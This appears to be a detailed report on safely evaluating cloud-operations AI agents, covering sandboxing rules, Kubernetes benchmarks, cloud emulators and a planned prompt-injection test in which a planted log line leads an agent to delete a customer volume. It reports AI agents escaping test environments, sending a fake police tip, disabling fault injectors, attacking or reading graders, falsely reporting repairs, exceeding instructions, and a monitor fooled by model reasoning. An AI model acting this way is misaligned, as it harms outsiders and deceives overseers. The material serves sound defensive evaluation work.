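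Anthropic now requires outside partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of rules. Test environments have no internet access by default and can contact only the model's own API, and the API keys are kept outside the environment. Before every evaluation, partners verify these restrictions, have the model try to get out under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved. Anthropic also wants them to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access, because an instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the network.

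Anthropic found that its new blocking program would reliably have caught its three main incidents. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterward and relies on the model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Evaluators should therefore also monitor actions and network traffic. Unusual traffic alerted AISI, which stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI is now building real-time monitoring and finer network controls for its cyber tests, and its staff must justify internet access each time instead of having it by default. OpenAI tightened its infrastructure, which it said came "at the cost of research velocity".

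In October, Anthropic extended its restrictions beyond cybersecurity. It had found cases in other evaluations and in internal use where Claude submitted real forms, exploited a flaw in a university's server or reached public data that normally costs money. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't cover submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic found it more than two months later, a delay the police called unacceptable, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

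Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones, with minimal effects. They may be more informative for cloud testing, because many of the agents were doing ordinary work when they went wrong. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, and that the company has dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. When Anthropic tested its blocking tools, they stopped every reported case, which is encouraging but weak evidence about problems that nobody has found yet.

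### Fencing in a cloud account

A live cloud test can't fully follow Anthropic's default rule, because the agent has to reach the cloud provider as well as the model. Evaluators can still limit the damage with separate accounts, spending limits, expiring credentials and outbound network rules, but each makes the test less like a company's real cloud.

If the agent works in a separate account, it can delete everything there without affecting a real business. But real companies often connect their accounts through shared logs and cross-account permissions. At PocketOS, an agent working in staging could destroy production because it found a token that covered both. To test for that failure safely, evaluators need a second disposable account that stands in for production, with some of the same careless connections.

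Spending limits protect the team from an agent that starts hundreds of servers, and they leave a hijacked agent with less computing power to use against others. Billing figures can lag behind use, so a cap on the number and size of servers works faster than a cap on money. An agent that reaches the cap is refused, possibly halfway through a sensible repair, when a paying customer's agent might not be. The cap also keeps evaluators from seeing how large a bill the agent would have run up, a harm some of them will want to measure.

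Credentials that expire soon after a trial are of little use to anyone who obtains a copy. But a forgotten token is dangerous because it still works, so an agent that can find only expired ones will look safer than it is. A reasonable compromise is to plant a long-lived token that is valid only in the test accounts and revoke it when the trial ends.

Outbound network rules can determine whether an attack succeeds. A planted instruction may tell the agent to send a configuration file to an outside address, or to install a fix from a source the attacker controls, as in the attacks by Pasquini and colleagues. If the network blocks both, the attack fails even if the agent follows the instruction. Evaluators can avoid this by running the outside address and the software source themselves, inside the permitted network. They also need to restrict the agent's credentials, because a rule that allows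 all connections to the provider's addresses doesn't distinguish the test account from other customers' accounts.

It is better for the prompt to forbid the agent only from acting outside the test accounts and to leave its choices inside them open. A prompt that forbids deleting the customer volume protects the attack's target, and Shah's results show how much a simple instruction not to fix anything can reduce hijacking. The blocking program should likewise stop only actions outside the test accounts. If it stops a deletion inside the account, the evaluators learn that the agent tried, but not whether the provider's permission check would have allowed it or what the agent would have done next.

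### Why keep any live trials?

AISI gave its agents internet access because capable human attackers have it, and a test without it could underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic's rules for partners may also allow internet access. When an evaluation needs it, Anthropic will work with the evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

Anthropic's attempts to recreate its incidents offline also show why some questions are hard to settle without real systems. In a simulated version of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved roughly 30 percent of the time. In a replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is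 therefore cautious about how far the results apply to the real world. Its testing before release also had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

None of this justifies testing on outsiders, who bore the risk in these incidents without agreeing to it and in some cases learned of it months later. Cloud evaluators can avoid this more easily than testers who give an agent access to the whole internet, because they can own everything the agent is supposed to touch. They have the strongest reason to use the live service when the result depends on the provider's behaviour, such as whether a deletion through an older API takes effect immediately.

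Testers can also limit the number of live trials. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per trial of acting outside its boundary, and the trials are independent, the chance of at least one such event is 78 percent in 1,500 trials and 5 percent in 50. Fifty trials are too few to measure a rare failure, but they are enough to check whether the provider's responses to the important calls match those of a stand-in.

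## Can evaluators run their own cluster instead?

Much of the software behind a company's cloud systems is open source, so evaluators can install it on machines they control and let the agent work there. If the agent deletes a volume in a self-run cluster, the data is really gone, but no business depended on it. The evaluators also decide when the software changes, can cut the machines off from the internet, and can give every trial its own cluster. However, a self-run cluster lacks the services that only the cloud provider runs, such as its permission system and billing.

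### Kubernetes in brief

Most of these tests use Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs applications across a group of machines called a cluster. The applications come packaged in containers, which Kubernetes runs in small units called pods. An engineer declares what should be running, such as three copies of a web server, and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the cluster to match. If a pod crashes, Kubernetes starts another. Engineers and agents inspect and change the cluster with a command-line program called kubectl.

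Cloud providers also rent out managed clusters built on Kubernetes. A test cluster therefore handles an agent's kubectl commands with much the same code as a production cluster, including the code for error messages and Kubernetes' own permission checks. A test cluster can run on modest hardware. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have run its benchmark on hardware ranging from a single laptop to clusters of several machines.

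### From AIOpsLab to SREGym

*AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) worked out much of the basic setup. It installs a demonstration application on Kubernetes, such as a social network or a hotel booking system, sends it artificial user traffic, and introduces a fault. A program called the orchestrator gives the agent a short list of actions and carries out the ones the agent picks on the cluster. The tasks range from noticing a fault to repairing it.

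*ITBench* (Jha, 2025) extended the idea from reliability to security compliance and cost management. Jha reported that agents resolved 13.8 percent of the reliability scenarios, 25.2 percent of the compliance scenarios and none of the cost scenarios. Those figures date from February 2025 and are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

SREGym takes 34 of its 90 problems from these two predecessors. Its name comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping running services healthy. Each problem has an environment, an interface, a set of faults and two outcome checks.

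The environment is an application with its databases and simulated users, all running on Kubernetes. The largest application, a train ticket system, has 40 services. The agent interacts with the environment through MCP servers. Four let it query metrics, search logs, inspect traces and run kubectl commands, and a fifth accepts its answers. Evaluators can therefore connect almost any agent, whereas they must adapt agents that don't already work with AIOpsLab's orchestrator.

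Fault injection means deliberately breaking the system in a known way. SREGym has 47 kinds of fault, from a wrong network port in a configuration file to a disk that sometimes fails to read. Clark and colleagues try to inject defects rather than symptoms. If a tool kills a pod every minute, the agent can only fix the problem by stopping the tool. In the disk-space test, a program that keeps writing junk files would have the same flaw. Switching off log rotation, the routine that deletes old logs, would be better because it gives the agent a real defect to find and repair.

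The agent first submits a written diagnosis, which a language model compares with the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions. The resulting verdicts matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. The agent then makes its repair, and a program checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again. A run counts as an end-to-end success only if the diagnosis is correct and the repair works.

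### What background noise does to a diagnosis

Real systems always have minor problems, so SREGym can add noise, meaning brief disturbances that are unrelated to the fault and go away on their own. Every five minutes in the noisy runs, SREGym picked two disturbances at random, such as a restarting pod or a slow network, and ran each for two minutes.

Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, a research agent built for reliability work, and two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each combination of agent and model attempted every problem three times without noise and three times with it, for 270 runs per condition. The table gives success rates in percent.

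| Agent and model | Diagnosis, no noise | Diagnosis, noise | End to end, no noise | End to end, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 | 62.6 | 60.7 | 53.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 59.3 | 53.3 | 45.9 |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 | 51.5 | 54.8 | 39.6 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 27.4 | 26.7 |

Noise lowered the diagnosis rate by about ten percentage points for the three stronger combinations. The end-to-end difference for Kimi K2.5 is two runs out of 270, so it means little. Results on smaller groups of problems are even less reliable. On 13 problems with new kinds of failure, Claude Code succeeded in 48.7 percent of runs with noise and 28.2 percent without it, but with 39 runs per condition, that difference could well be chance.

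Judging by the transcripts, noise may hurt performance because the agents treated the first plausible anomaly they met as the cause, and sometimes dismissed evidence of the real fault when they read it later. Agents with this habit seem easy targets for attacks like those of Pasquini and colleagues, which worked by planting a false diagnosis in the telemetry. SREGym doesn't test such attacks, because its noise is accidental and never points to a harmful repair.

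### A restart loop that solved eight problems

On a real cluster, the agent can often change what an outcome check inspects. According to Clark and colleagues, the fault injectors in AIOpsLab and ITBench run as recognisable pods, which an agent can find and disable. The failure then disappears even though the agent has repaired nothing.

They also report that a generic loop that restarts pods "solves" 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) explain in *Incident-Arena* that ITBench's outcome check counts a scenario as repaired when its alert clears, and a restart can clear an alert without fixing the defect. SREGym checks the live system instead of the alerts and uses a proxy to hide the fault injectors from the agent.

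Fu and colleagues required the checks for each of their 20 tasks to pass a scripted correct repair and fail an agent that did nothing. They also had other agents look for ways to cheat. Even so, in an early version of the tasks, an agent attacked the pod that graded it instead of doing the work.

Agents also look for the grader without attacking it. In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model review the commands that agents ran while repairing infrastructure. They kept 27 warnings about 16,511 recorded commands, and 22 of the warnings were about attempts to probe the evaluation itself. One agent ran the grading script and read the files with its scores, and another downloaded the published solution twice. The review was incomplete, so the true number could be higher.

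For the disk-space test, it is safest to run the outcome check from outside the cluster, with credentials that the agent never sees. The check should read a few known customer records and compare them with a copy. Looking only for a volume with the right name isn't enough, because an agent that deleted the customer volume and then created an empty one to get the application running would pass. The check also shouldn't rely on the alert, because an agent could silence the alert and leave the disk full.

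Hiding the check gets harder as the agent's permissions grow. An agent with administrator access to the whole cluster can see every pod, including the evaluators'. Incident-Arena avoids this by giving agents narrow permissions, but a team that wants to recreate PocketOS needs the agent to find a token with broad permissions. That team should keep its injectors and graders on separate machines.

### When the service works and the repair is still bad

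Incident-Arena tests whether a repair is safe and lasting as well as effective. Its tasks use an online shop, a business management system and a chat system modelled on Slack. Each trial starts with a fresh, small Kubernetes cluster on a rented server, and the agent has an hour to work. The agent's pod has no direct internet access, and a proxy lets it contact only the model's provider and sites that host software packages. These restrictions are much tighter than a test on the live service allows.

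When the agent finishes, artificial users keep sending requests for three minutes while a program measures errors and delays. A second set of tests then restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. It also checks that the agent changed only what the task permitted and that protected data is intact. A trial must meet both sets of requirements to pass, and no language model is used in the grading.

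In 3,000 trials with ten models, the best configuration passed 64.3 percent of the time. The service recovered in 2,129 trials, but nearly half of those (990) failed the safety checks. Evaluators who checked only whether the service was working would have wrongly passed them. In 782 failed trials, a change held when the agent declared success but didn't survive a restart or the next trigger. In 448, the agent changed a setting that the task didn't permit. The list of permitted changes is narrow, so some of these might be acceptable at a real company, but 261 of them affected a different subsystem from the one with the fault.

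Fu and colleagues also showed that an agent's report can be unreliable. They built a version of one task in which an outside process broke the database again about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault after a test write happened to succeed in the brief interval before the fault returned. All 11 trials failed the outcome checks.

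InfraBench, which uses containers, virtual machines and physical servers instead of Kubernetes, found a similar gap between restoring a system and finishing the work. Gao and colleagues gave 18 combinations of agent and model three attempts at each of 12 tasks. The agents passed 91.5 percent of checks that the system worked, 80.9 percent of checks that the repair would last, and 38.9 percent of checks that they had cleaned up afterward. Only two tasks had cleanup checks, so the last figure may not apply to other tasks.

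Agents caused some of the damage just by inspecting the system. In one InfraBench task, the agent had to recover a database from its log of recent changes. Opening the database before copying the log could destroy the data needed for the recovery, and 13 of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes from results like these that companies should give agents more authority only after tests at that level of authority have shown recovery with acceptable side effects. An agent that diagnosed the full disk well with read-only tools would still have to pass a test in which it can delete volumes.

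### "Delete the old one"

Vague instructions can also lead agents to do damage. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this with 69 routine operations jobs, such as restarting a deployment or deleting stale files. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread. The environment and the correct action stayed the same.

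For each job, the researchers listed what the agent should change and what it had to leave alone. A program compared the state before and after each run and checked the differences against these lists. In the runs where agents acted, they went beyond the instruction 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the time, depending on the agent and model. Across all runs, the range was lower, at 27.0 to 46.3 percent, because the agents often asked a question or stopped without changing anything.

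Vague descriptions of the target reduced accuracy the most. When agents acted on an instruction that named a unique target, they did exactly the right thing 67.9 percent of the time. When they acted on the vaguest descriptions, which fitted several objects, this fell to 8.6 percent. Agents were almost as likely to act when the possible damage was greater, doing so in 64.0 percent of runs that affected shared or production systems and 65.5 percent of runs that affected something contained.

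These rates may not apply to the strongest agents, since the models tested included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers had also turned off the step in which a user confirms each action. Their kubectl was an imitation, so they were not running their own cluster, but the same comparison of states would work on a real one.

In the disk-space test, the user tells the agent to clear the alert but not what to delete. That is realistic, but the agent could guess wrongly even without an attack. The planted line also supplies a detail the user left out, the name of a volume. Evaluators could run the test with the vague instruction and again with one that names the log files to remove. If the attack succeeds much more often with the vague instruction, users can partly protect themselves by being specific. Ji and colleagues didn't include attackers, so their results don't show whether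 specific instructions make attacks less likely to succeed.

### Adding an attacker to the disk-space test

SREGym, InfraBench and Incident-Arena are reliability tests that include faults but no attacker. To turn one into a security test, evaluators have to add a way for an outsider to plant text, a target worth attacking, a check for whether the attacker's goal was achieved, and control trials without the planted text. Pasquini and colleagues have already attacked agents on demonstration applications like those AIOpsLab and SREGym use, so the approach is practical.

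To set up the disk-space test, the evaluators switch off log rotation and send traffic until the disk is almost full and the monitoring system raises its alert. They send the planted line through the application's public interface. They then give the agent MCP servers like SREGym's for reading logs and metrics and running kubectl commands.

The agent will probably see the planted line. Agents in SREGym ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands on average before they first changed anything, and reading container logs was among the most common. Disturbances unrelated to the attack would make the test more realistic, but the evaluators should run them on the same schedule with and without the attack. Otherwise they may mistake the effect of the disturbances for the effect of the planted line.

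If the agent asks to delete a claim on a volume that a running pod still uses, Kubernetes accepts the request but doesn't delete the claim until the pod stops. Evaluators who check immediately would find the customer records intact and count the attack as failed, although the next restart would destroy the records. They should restart the application before the final check, as Fu and colleagues do.

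Storage can also make the task impossible by accident. Small clusters often come with a simple driver that stores volumes as folders on the machine's own disk and can't enlarge them. Evaluators who want the agent to be able to expand the full volume need a storage driver that supports expansion.

Once the setup works, tests are easier to repeat than in a cloud account. Trials can run in parallel without alarms from one appearing in another and without sharing a provider's request limits, and deleting the cluster cleans up after each trial. Model fees may be the main expense. At the average costs Fu and colleagues report, their 3,000 trials come to roughly $7,400 in fees, not counting the servers or the work of building the tasks.

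### The same fault on a different day

A second team can install the same versions of the software years later, which it can't do with a live cloud service. Fu and colleagues fix every software image to an exact copy for this reason. Trials can still differ, because pods start in a different order, requests arrive at slightly different moments, and a fault that crashes a service in one run may only slow it down in the next.

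One of SREGym's problems, the collapse of a hotel booking system, requires the right events in the right order. Clark and colleagues set the system to give up on internal requests after 50 milliseconds and retry them up to 30 times. They then sent it 3,000 requests a second and briefly overloaded the processors. The retries caused more delays, which caused more retries, and the system stayed overloaded after the original disturbance had ended. To control the order of events, they schedule the faults, noise and checks from a single program.

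This variation adds to the variation in the agent's own behaviour. GPT-6 Astra passed 59 percent of its Incident-Arena trials, but Fu and colleagues estimate that its chance of passing the same task three times in a row averages only 41 percent across tasks. Their figures can't separate the cluster's contribution to this inconsistency from the model's. Giving the agent frozen data removes the cluster's contribution. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* does this with saved incidents, but Clark and colleagues object that a snapshot reduces troubleshooting to sorting through logs.

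As in live testing, evaluators should wait until the planted line is searchable before they start the agent, and record whether the agent read it.

### What the provider keeps to itself

Evaluators can't install some parts of a cloud themselves. AWS, for example, doesn't distribute the software that checks permissions across its services, calculates the bill or runs its managed databases. Evaluators can run an ordinary database in their cluster, but the provider's version adds its own backups, deletion rules and recovery periods. PocketOS lost its production volume to a deletion rule of this kind.

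Evaluators could still reproduce part of the PocketOS failure. Kubernetes has its own permissions and access tokens, so they could create separate staging and production areas in one cluster and leave a token that works in both where the agent might find it. This would show whether the agent uses a token it was never meant to have, but not whether Railway's API would have accepted the request or whether the customer could have undone the deletion.

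Even managed Kubernetes depends on the provider in ways that a self-run cluster does not. Gao and colleagues give the example of pods that can't start because the cluster has run out of network addresses. In a managed cluster, the cause may lie in the provider's network settings, which the agent needs the provider's permission to change. They consider self-managed clusters useful for controlled experiments, but say that claims about a particular provider require tests on that provider's service. InfraBench doesn't include such tests yet.

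SREGym's 40-service application is also much smaller than the systems at the largest technology companies, which run thousands of services, so an agent has fewer places to look for a fault and fewer things it can break by accident. This may not matter much for the disk-space test, since the attack needs only one log and one volume. But if the agent would normally enlarge the disk through AWS's own API, kubectl is the wrong tool to test, and the evaluators need something that can respond to AWS calls.

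## How well do cloud emulators imitate the provider?

An emulator can respond to AWS calls without an AWS account. Programmers use emulators to test software cheaply before running it in the cloud, and evaluators can also connect an agent's tools to one. Two common AWS emulators are Moto, an open-source Python project, and LocalStack, a commercial product that began as open source and took much of its behaviour from Moto.

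### A record instead of a server

When an agent asks AWS for a new server, AWS starts one on its own hardware and begins charging for it. An emulator given the same request records a name, state and location for the server, then returns a response in AWS's format. *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a server can't run real workloads, because it exists only as a record. But the record is enough to keep state between calls.

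Some emulators do more than this for certain operations. According to LocalStack (2026), its command for starting a fleet of servers now starts real containers, where it used to return a mock response. Evaluators therefore have to find out how the emulator implements each operation they need.

To connect an agent, testers run the emulator on their own machine and point the agent's AWS tools to the emulator's local address. AWS's general MCP server is unsuitable because it forwards every call to the real services, so testers need an MCP server that runs locally and lets them choose where it sends calls.

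An emulator can save a lot of time. In the invented timetable for the live test, provisioning, seeding and restoring took 33 of the 40 minutes per trial. If an emulator cut those three stages to one minute in total, the 1,500 trials would take 200 hours instead of 1,000. Each trial could also have its own emulator, so no agent would see another trial's alarms.

### Three operations in ten

The developers of Moto and LocalStack write most of this behaviour by hand, working from AWS's documentation. AWS has more than 240 services and keeps changing them. Bhatnagar and colleagues report that LocalStack, which they consider the most mature emulator, covered 95 services after ten years of work by more than 800 contributors. They also counted the operations Moto emulated in four services.

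| Service | AWS operations | In Moto | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC2 (servers, volumes and networks) | 571 | 177 | 31% |
| DynamoDB (a database) | 57 | 39 | 68% |
| Network Firewall | 45 | 5 | 11% |
| EKS (managed Kubernetes) | 58 | 15 | 26% |
| All four | 731 | 236 | 32% |

The count dates from mid-2025, so Moto may cover more now. The four services aren't a random sample, so 32 percent is a poor estimate for AWS as a whole. For the disk-space test, evaluators should check whether Moto supports the EC2 operations that create, enlarge, detach and delete volumes. If it does, the missing 69 percent of EC2 may not matter.

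Gaps in an emulator's coverage could still matter if the agent does something the evaluators didn't expect. A careful agent might copy the data to a new volume before changing the old one, which takes more kinds of API calls than just deleting the old volume. The gaps could therefore stop a careful agent more often than a reckless one.

Vendors usually count emulated services, which is a much looser measure than counting operations, because a service with 5 of its 45 operations emulated would still count as one. LocalStack's *Choose your plan* advertises more than 30 emulated services on the free plan and more than 110 on a higher one. LocalStack warns that its table of services doesn't indicate how much of each API works.

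Project Vera's *No More Manual Mocks* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, wrongly attributes the 11 percent firewall figure to LocalStack. In the paper, that figure is for Moto, and LocalStack didn't emulate the firewall service at all.

### Deleting a network that still has a gateway

An emulator can support an operation but implement it incorrectly. On AWS, a virtual private cloud (VPC) is a private network for a customer's servers, and an internet gateway connects it to the internet. AWS refuses to delete a VPC that still has a gateway attached and returns a DependencyViolation error. Bhatnagar and colleagues report that the emulator accepts the deletion.

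Suppose a planted instruction tells an agent to delete a company's network, and the agent sends the call. The emulator deletes the network from its records, so the outcome check counts a successful attack. AWS refuses the first call because a gateway is still attached to the network, and the agent has to decide whether to stop, ask the user, or remove the gateway and try again. If 30 of 100 agents sent the call but only 12 would remove the gateway and try again after a refusal, the attack success rate would be 30 percent on the emulator and 12 percent on AWS.

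The same mistake can also hide damage. On AWS, an agent that kept trying to delete the network would detach the gateway first, which would cut the company's servers off from the internet even if the deletion never succeeded. On the emulator, the agent has no reason to touch the gateway, so evaluators wouldn't learn that it was willing to cause an outage.

Missing operations hide harm more directly. Moto could create a firewall but not delete one. If an attacker persuaded the agent to delete the firewall, the call would fail and the firewall would remain. A check of only the final state would count the attack as a failure, although the agent had tried to delete the firewall. Evaluators can catch this by recording the calls an agent attempts as well as the changes that result.

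A similar rule affects the disk-space test. AWS won't delete a volume while it is attached to a server. If the emulator lacks that rule, the agent can destroy the customer volume with one call, whereas on AWS it would first have to detach the volume and interrupt the application. Testers can easily check for the rule before the test by attaching a volume, trying to delete it, and seeing whether the deletion fails.

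Timing is harder to copy. In *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent Azure, Microsoft's cloud, two simultaneous requests to add different subnets to the same network. Azure accepted one and rejected the other because it was still changing the network. An emulator that updates its record instantly would probably accept both. An agent that makes several changes at once would then never have to handle an error it could meet on the live service.

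### Learning the rules from the manual

In *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, Mazhar, Alam and colleagues looked for differences between emulators and the real cloud. Bhatnagar and colleagues later proposed having a language model write the emulator and then correct such differences automatically. The model finishes this work before the test, instead of composing each tool response during it. The finished emulator is ordinary software, so the same calls from the same starting state should get the same answers.

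A program first divides the provider's documentation by type of resource, because the EC2 manual alone has more than 4,000 pages. The language model then describes each type as a state machine, which lists the facts the emulator must store about a resource, the operations that can change them, and the conditions for each change.

The paper's example is a public IP address, which lets a server communicate with the internet through a network interface. The state machine stores the address's status, its region and the attached interface, if there is one. It has three operations:

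- Creating the address records its region.
- Associating it with an interface requires both to be in the same region. The emulator then updates both records, so that each refers to the other.
- Destroying it requires that no interface is attached.

If a condition fails, the emulator should return the same error code as the real cloud. When the emulator deleted the network, it lacked a condition like the one on destroying an address.

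The model has to describe every operation using only four basic steps: reading a value, writing one, checking a condition, and calling an operation on another resource. A program that engineers write once, by hand, runs these descriptions. When an operation refers to a resource that the model hasn't described yet, the model leaves a placeholder and a later pass fills it in.

A program then checks for consistency. It looks for operations that should only read a resource but also change it, and for calls to resources that the documentation doesn't connect. It also checks that every resource another one depends on has its own description, and that nobody can delete a resource that still contains others. The model rewrites the parts that fail.

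An emulator built this way could still reproduce a mistake in the documentation, so the last step compares it with the real cloud. A program generates short sequences of calls that each test one condition, and runs them on both the emulator and the cloud. When the results differ, the model diagnoses whether its description or the documentation is wrong and updates the emulator. This step needs a real account, but the team pays for it only when revising the emulator, not in every trial.

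Bhatnagar and colleagues want error codes to match exactly but allow the wording of error messages to differ. They suggest that the emulator could also explain the cause of an error and propose a repair. That would help a programmer, but it could change the result of an agent test, because the agent reads the whole message and might be led to a workaround it wouldn't have found on AWS. Evaluators would need the emulator to match the wording as well, at least when it refuses a request.

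In preliminary tests, the prototype, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered all 45 Network Firewall operations and all of those in EC2 and DynamoDB. The researchers also ran 12 sequences of calls and compared the responses with AWS's. The prototype matched on 11, missing one of the four that tested unusual cases. An emulator that the same model wrote directly as code matched on only 3. It reported success when asked to start a server that was already running, and deleted networks without checking for gateways.

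The prototype achieved this without the final comparison step, which the researchers say improves it significantly, though they don't claim that the step would find every difference. They report comparable accuracy on Azure. But the 12 sequences, divided into creating resources, updating them and unusual cases, are very few. Even if they were a random sample, 11 matches out of 12 would be compatible with a true match rate as low as about 62 percent. A security test also depends on who may make a call, not only on whether the call works.

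### Everyone is an administrator by default

AWS keeps the rules for its permission checks in a service called Identity and Access Management (IAM). An emulator can store the same rules without applying them.

According to Moto's *IAM-like Access Control*, Moto doesn't authenticate requests by default. It starts to do so only if the user sets a number of initial calls to let through unchecked, which evaluators can use to create users and resources. The number must match the calls their setup makes. If they set it to 40 and the setup makes only 38, the agent's first two calls go unchecked, and one of them could be a deletion.

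Moto's documentation describes these access controls as "very basic". Moto also offers the setting in a second form, for use inside a Python test, but according to a note in Moto's *test_s3_auth.py*, this form doesn't work when Moto runs as a server. An agent with its own tools would normally reach Moto as a server, so its evaluators should use the first form.

LocalStack doesn't enforce permissions by default either. According to its *IAM Policy Enforcement*, anyone can use all of LocalStack's APIs without authentication until the user turns on enforcement at startup. LocalStack then checks the policies attached to users and resources, along with limits set for a user or a whole organisation. If it refuses a request, the error message names the action and the reason.

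According to LocalStack's *Identity and Access Management (IAM)*, requests run as the administrative root user unless someone configures other credentials. So besides switching enforcement on, evaluators have to create a user with limited permissions and give the agent that user's keys.

Evaluators also have to pay for LocalStack to enforce permissions. Its pricing page lists "basic" enforcement from the Base plan, at $39 per licence per month with annual billing, and "advanced" policy testing on the $89 Ultimate plan. The free Hobby plan doesn't enforce permissions, but it includes the operations for managing them, and LocalStack says it has implemented 151 of those 180 operations. An evaluator on the free plan can therefore write a rule against deleting volumes, attach it to the agent's user and read it back, but the emulator will still let the agent delete them.

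An emulator that doesn't check access would spoil a test based on PocketOS, where the agent used a stray token, because the agent's first credentials would already be enough to delete the production volume. The evaluators would see a deletion, but they wouldn't learn whether the agent would have looked for a token it was never meant to use.

Even a paid plan needs checking. LocalStack lists 52 operations on which it has tested enforcement and notes whether it ever saw each one allowed or denied. Eleven of them delete something, such as a database table, a stored file or a group of logs, and LocalStack had seen all 11 allowed but none denied. The list therefore gives no evidence that denials work for these operations, although they may, since LocalStack says it supports every operation in principle. The list also contains no EC2 operations, so it doesn't cover volumes. It may be out of date,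 since LocalStack (2026) mentions improvements to enforcement in its May release.

The list also shows that a rule can contain conditions on the region and the caller's identity, but not on the mark that AWS adds to requests from its own MCP servers. Evaluators who want to test a rule that applies only to agents will probably need the live service.

Evaluators can use two test users to check whether an emulator enforces the permission rules they depend on. For example, one user has permission to delete a volume, and the other has every permission except that one. If the emulator allows the first user's deletion and refuses the second's, it enforces that permission for this operation. Evaluators should repeat the test after every emulator update.

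### What IaC-Eval gave up when it left AWS

Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, replaced AWS with the emulator LocalStack in a published benchmark, IaC-Eval. The benchmark gives a language model 458 descriptions of cloud infrastructure and asks it to write the Terraform files that would create each one. Terraform checks whether the files are valid, and a second program checks whether they describe what the user wanted. The original version connected to AWS for the first check.

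They wanted to avoid the usual difficulties of live testing, such as managing accounts, accidentally creating real resources, interference between runs, and rate limits. Results also no longer depended on a particular account's restrictions.

The benchmark itself contained mistakes that would have distorted the scores on any backend, including the emulator. Only 59 percent of its reference answers had passed the planning step, in which Terraform previews changes before making them. Nekrasov and colleagues corrected the reference answers, along with 117 of the 458 programs that checked the user's intent.

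The paper checked configurations on LocalStack instead of AWS. If LocalStack accepts a configuration that AWS would reject, the model gets credit for infrastructure that could not be created on AWS. The paper's discussion of limitations covers the choice of model, tasks and provider, but not the accuracy of the emulator.

For this benchmark, the loss was probably small. The researchers classified the errors in files written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that 94.5 percent of the technical errors broke rules about how to describe a resource, such as using a setting that doesn't exist. Terraform can find most of these errors by comparing the files with its own definitions, regardless of what replaces the cloud. An agent that deletes volumes depends much more on how the cloud responds, so the success of this switch is weak evidence that an emulator would suit a security test.

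The scores don't isolate the emulator's effect either. GPT-4 succeeded on 19.4 percent of the tasks in the original version. GPT-4o succeeded on 27.1 percent in the new version, and on up to 62.6 percent when given relevant documentation. The model, the backend and many of the checks all changed between the two baseline results. To measure the effect of the emulator alone, a team would have to run the same files against both LocalStack and AWS.

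### A benchmark that needs an account

IaC-Eval's new version appeared in December 2025, the same month LocalStack announced that it would stop maintaining its free Community edition. On March 23, 2026, LocalStack began shipping a single image (a packaged copy of the software) that starts only with an account token. Users could bypass the requirement until April 6. LocalStack explained that accurate emulation had become more complex and costly to maintain, and that it wanted to work more closely with its users. Older versions still run without a token but get no updates or security fixes.

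A published benchmark that downloads the latest version of LocalStack now fails at startup for anyone without an account. One that specifies an older version still works, which helps reproducibility because a second team gets exactly the emulator the first team used. LocalStack warns that an older version will drift away from AWS. The company has a commercial interest in upgrades, but its warning agrees with what Graves observed about hand-written doubles.

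Teams that upgrade to LocalStack's March version have to rebuild any environments they saved, because it can't load state from earlier versions. That release also replaced Moto's permission code with LocalStack's own, so an agent could be refused different requests in the same test. The attack success rate could then change even if the agent hadn't. Anyone publishing results from an emulator should give its exact version and say whether permission enforcement was on.

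LocalStack's licence terms also restrict how evaluators can use it. The Hobby plan is only for non-commercial use and requires sharing usage data with LocalStack. Paid licences belong to individual people, and the company prices use by AI agents separately. LocalStack says it may temporarily limit tokens when many copies run at once, which could affect a team running hundreds of trials in parallel. Only the Enterprise plan includes a version that works entirely offline, so evaluators on other plans may have to allow the emulator a connection that they deny the agent. Non-commercial open-source projects can apply for a free Ultimate licence, which would suit many academic benchmarks, but other teams would still need their own access to LocalStack to rerun the tests.

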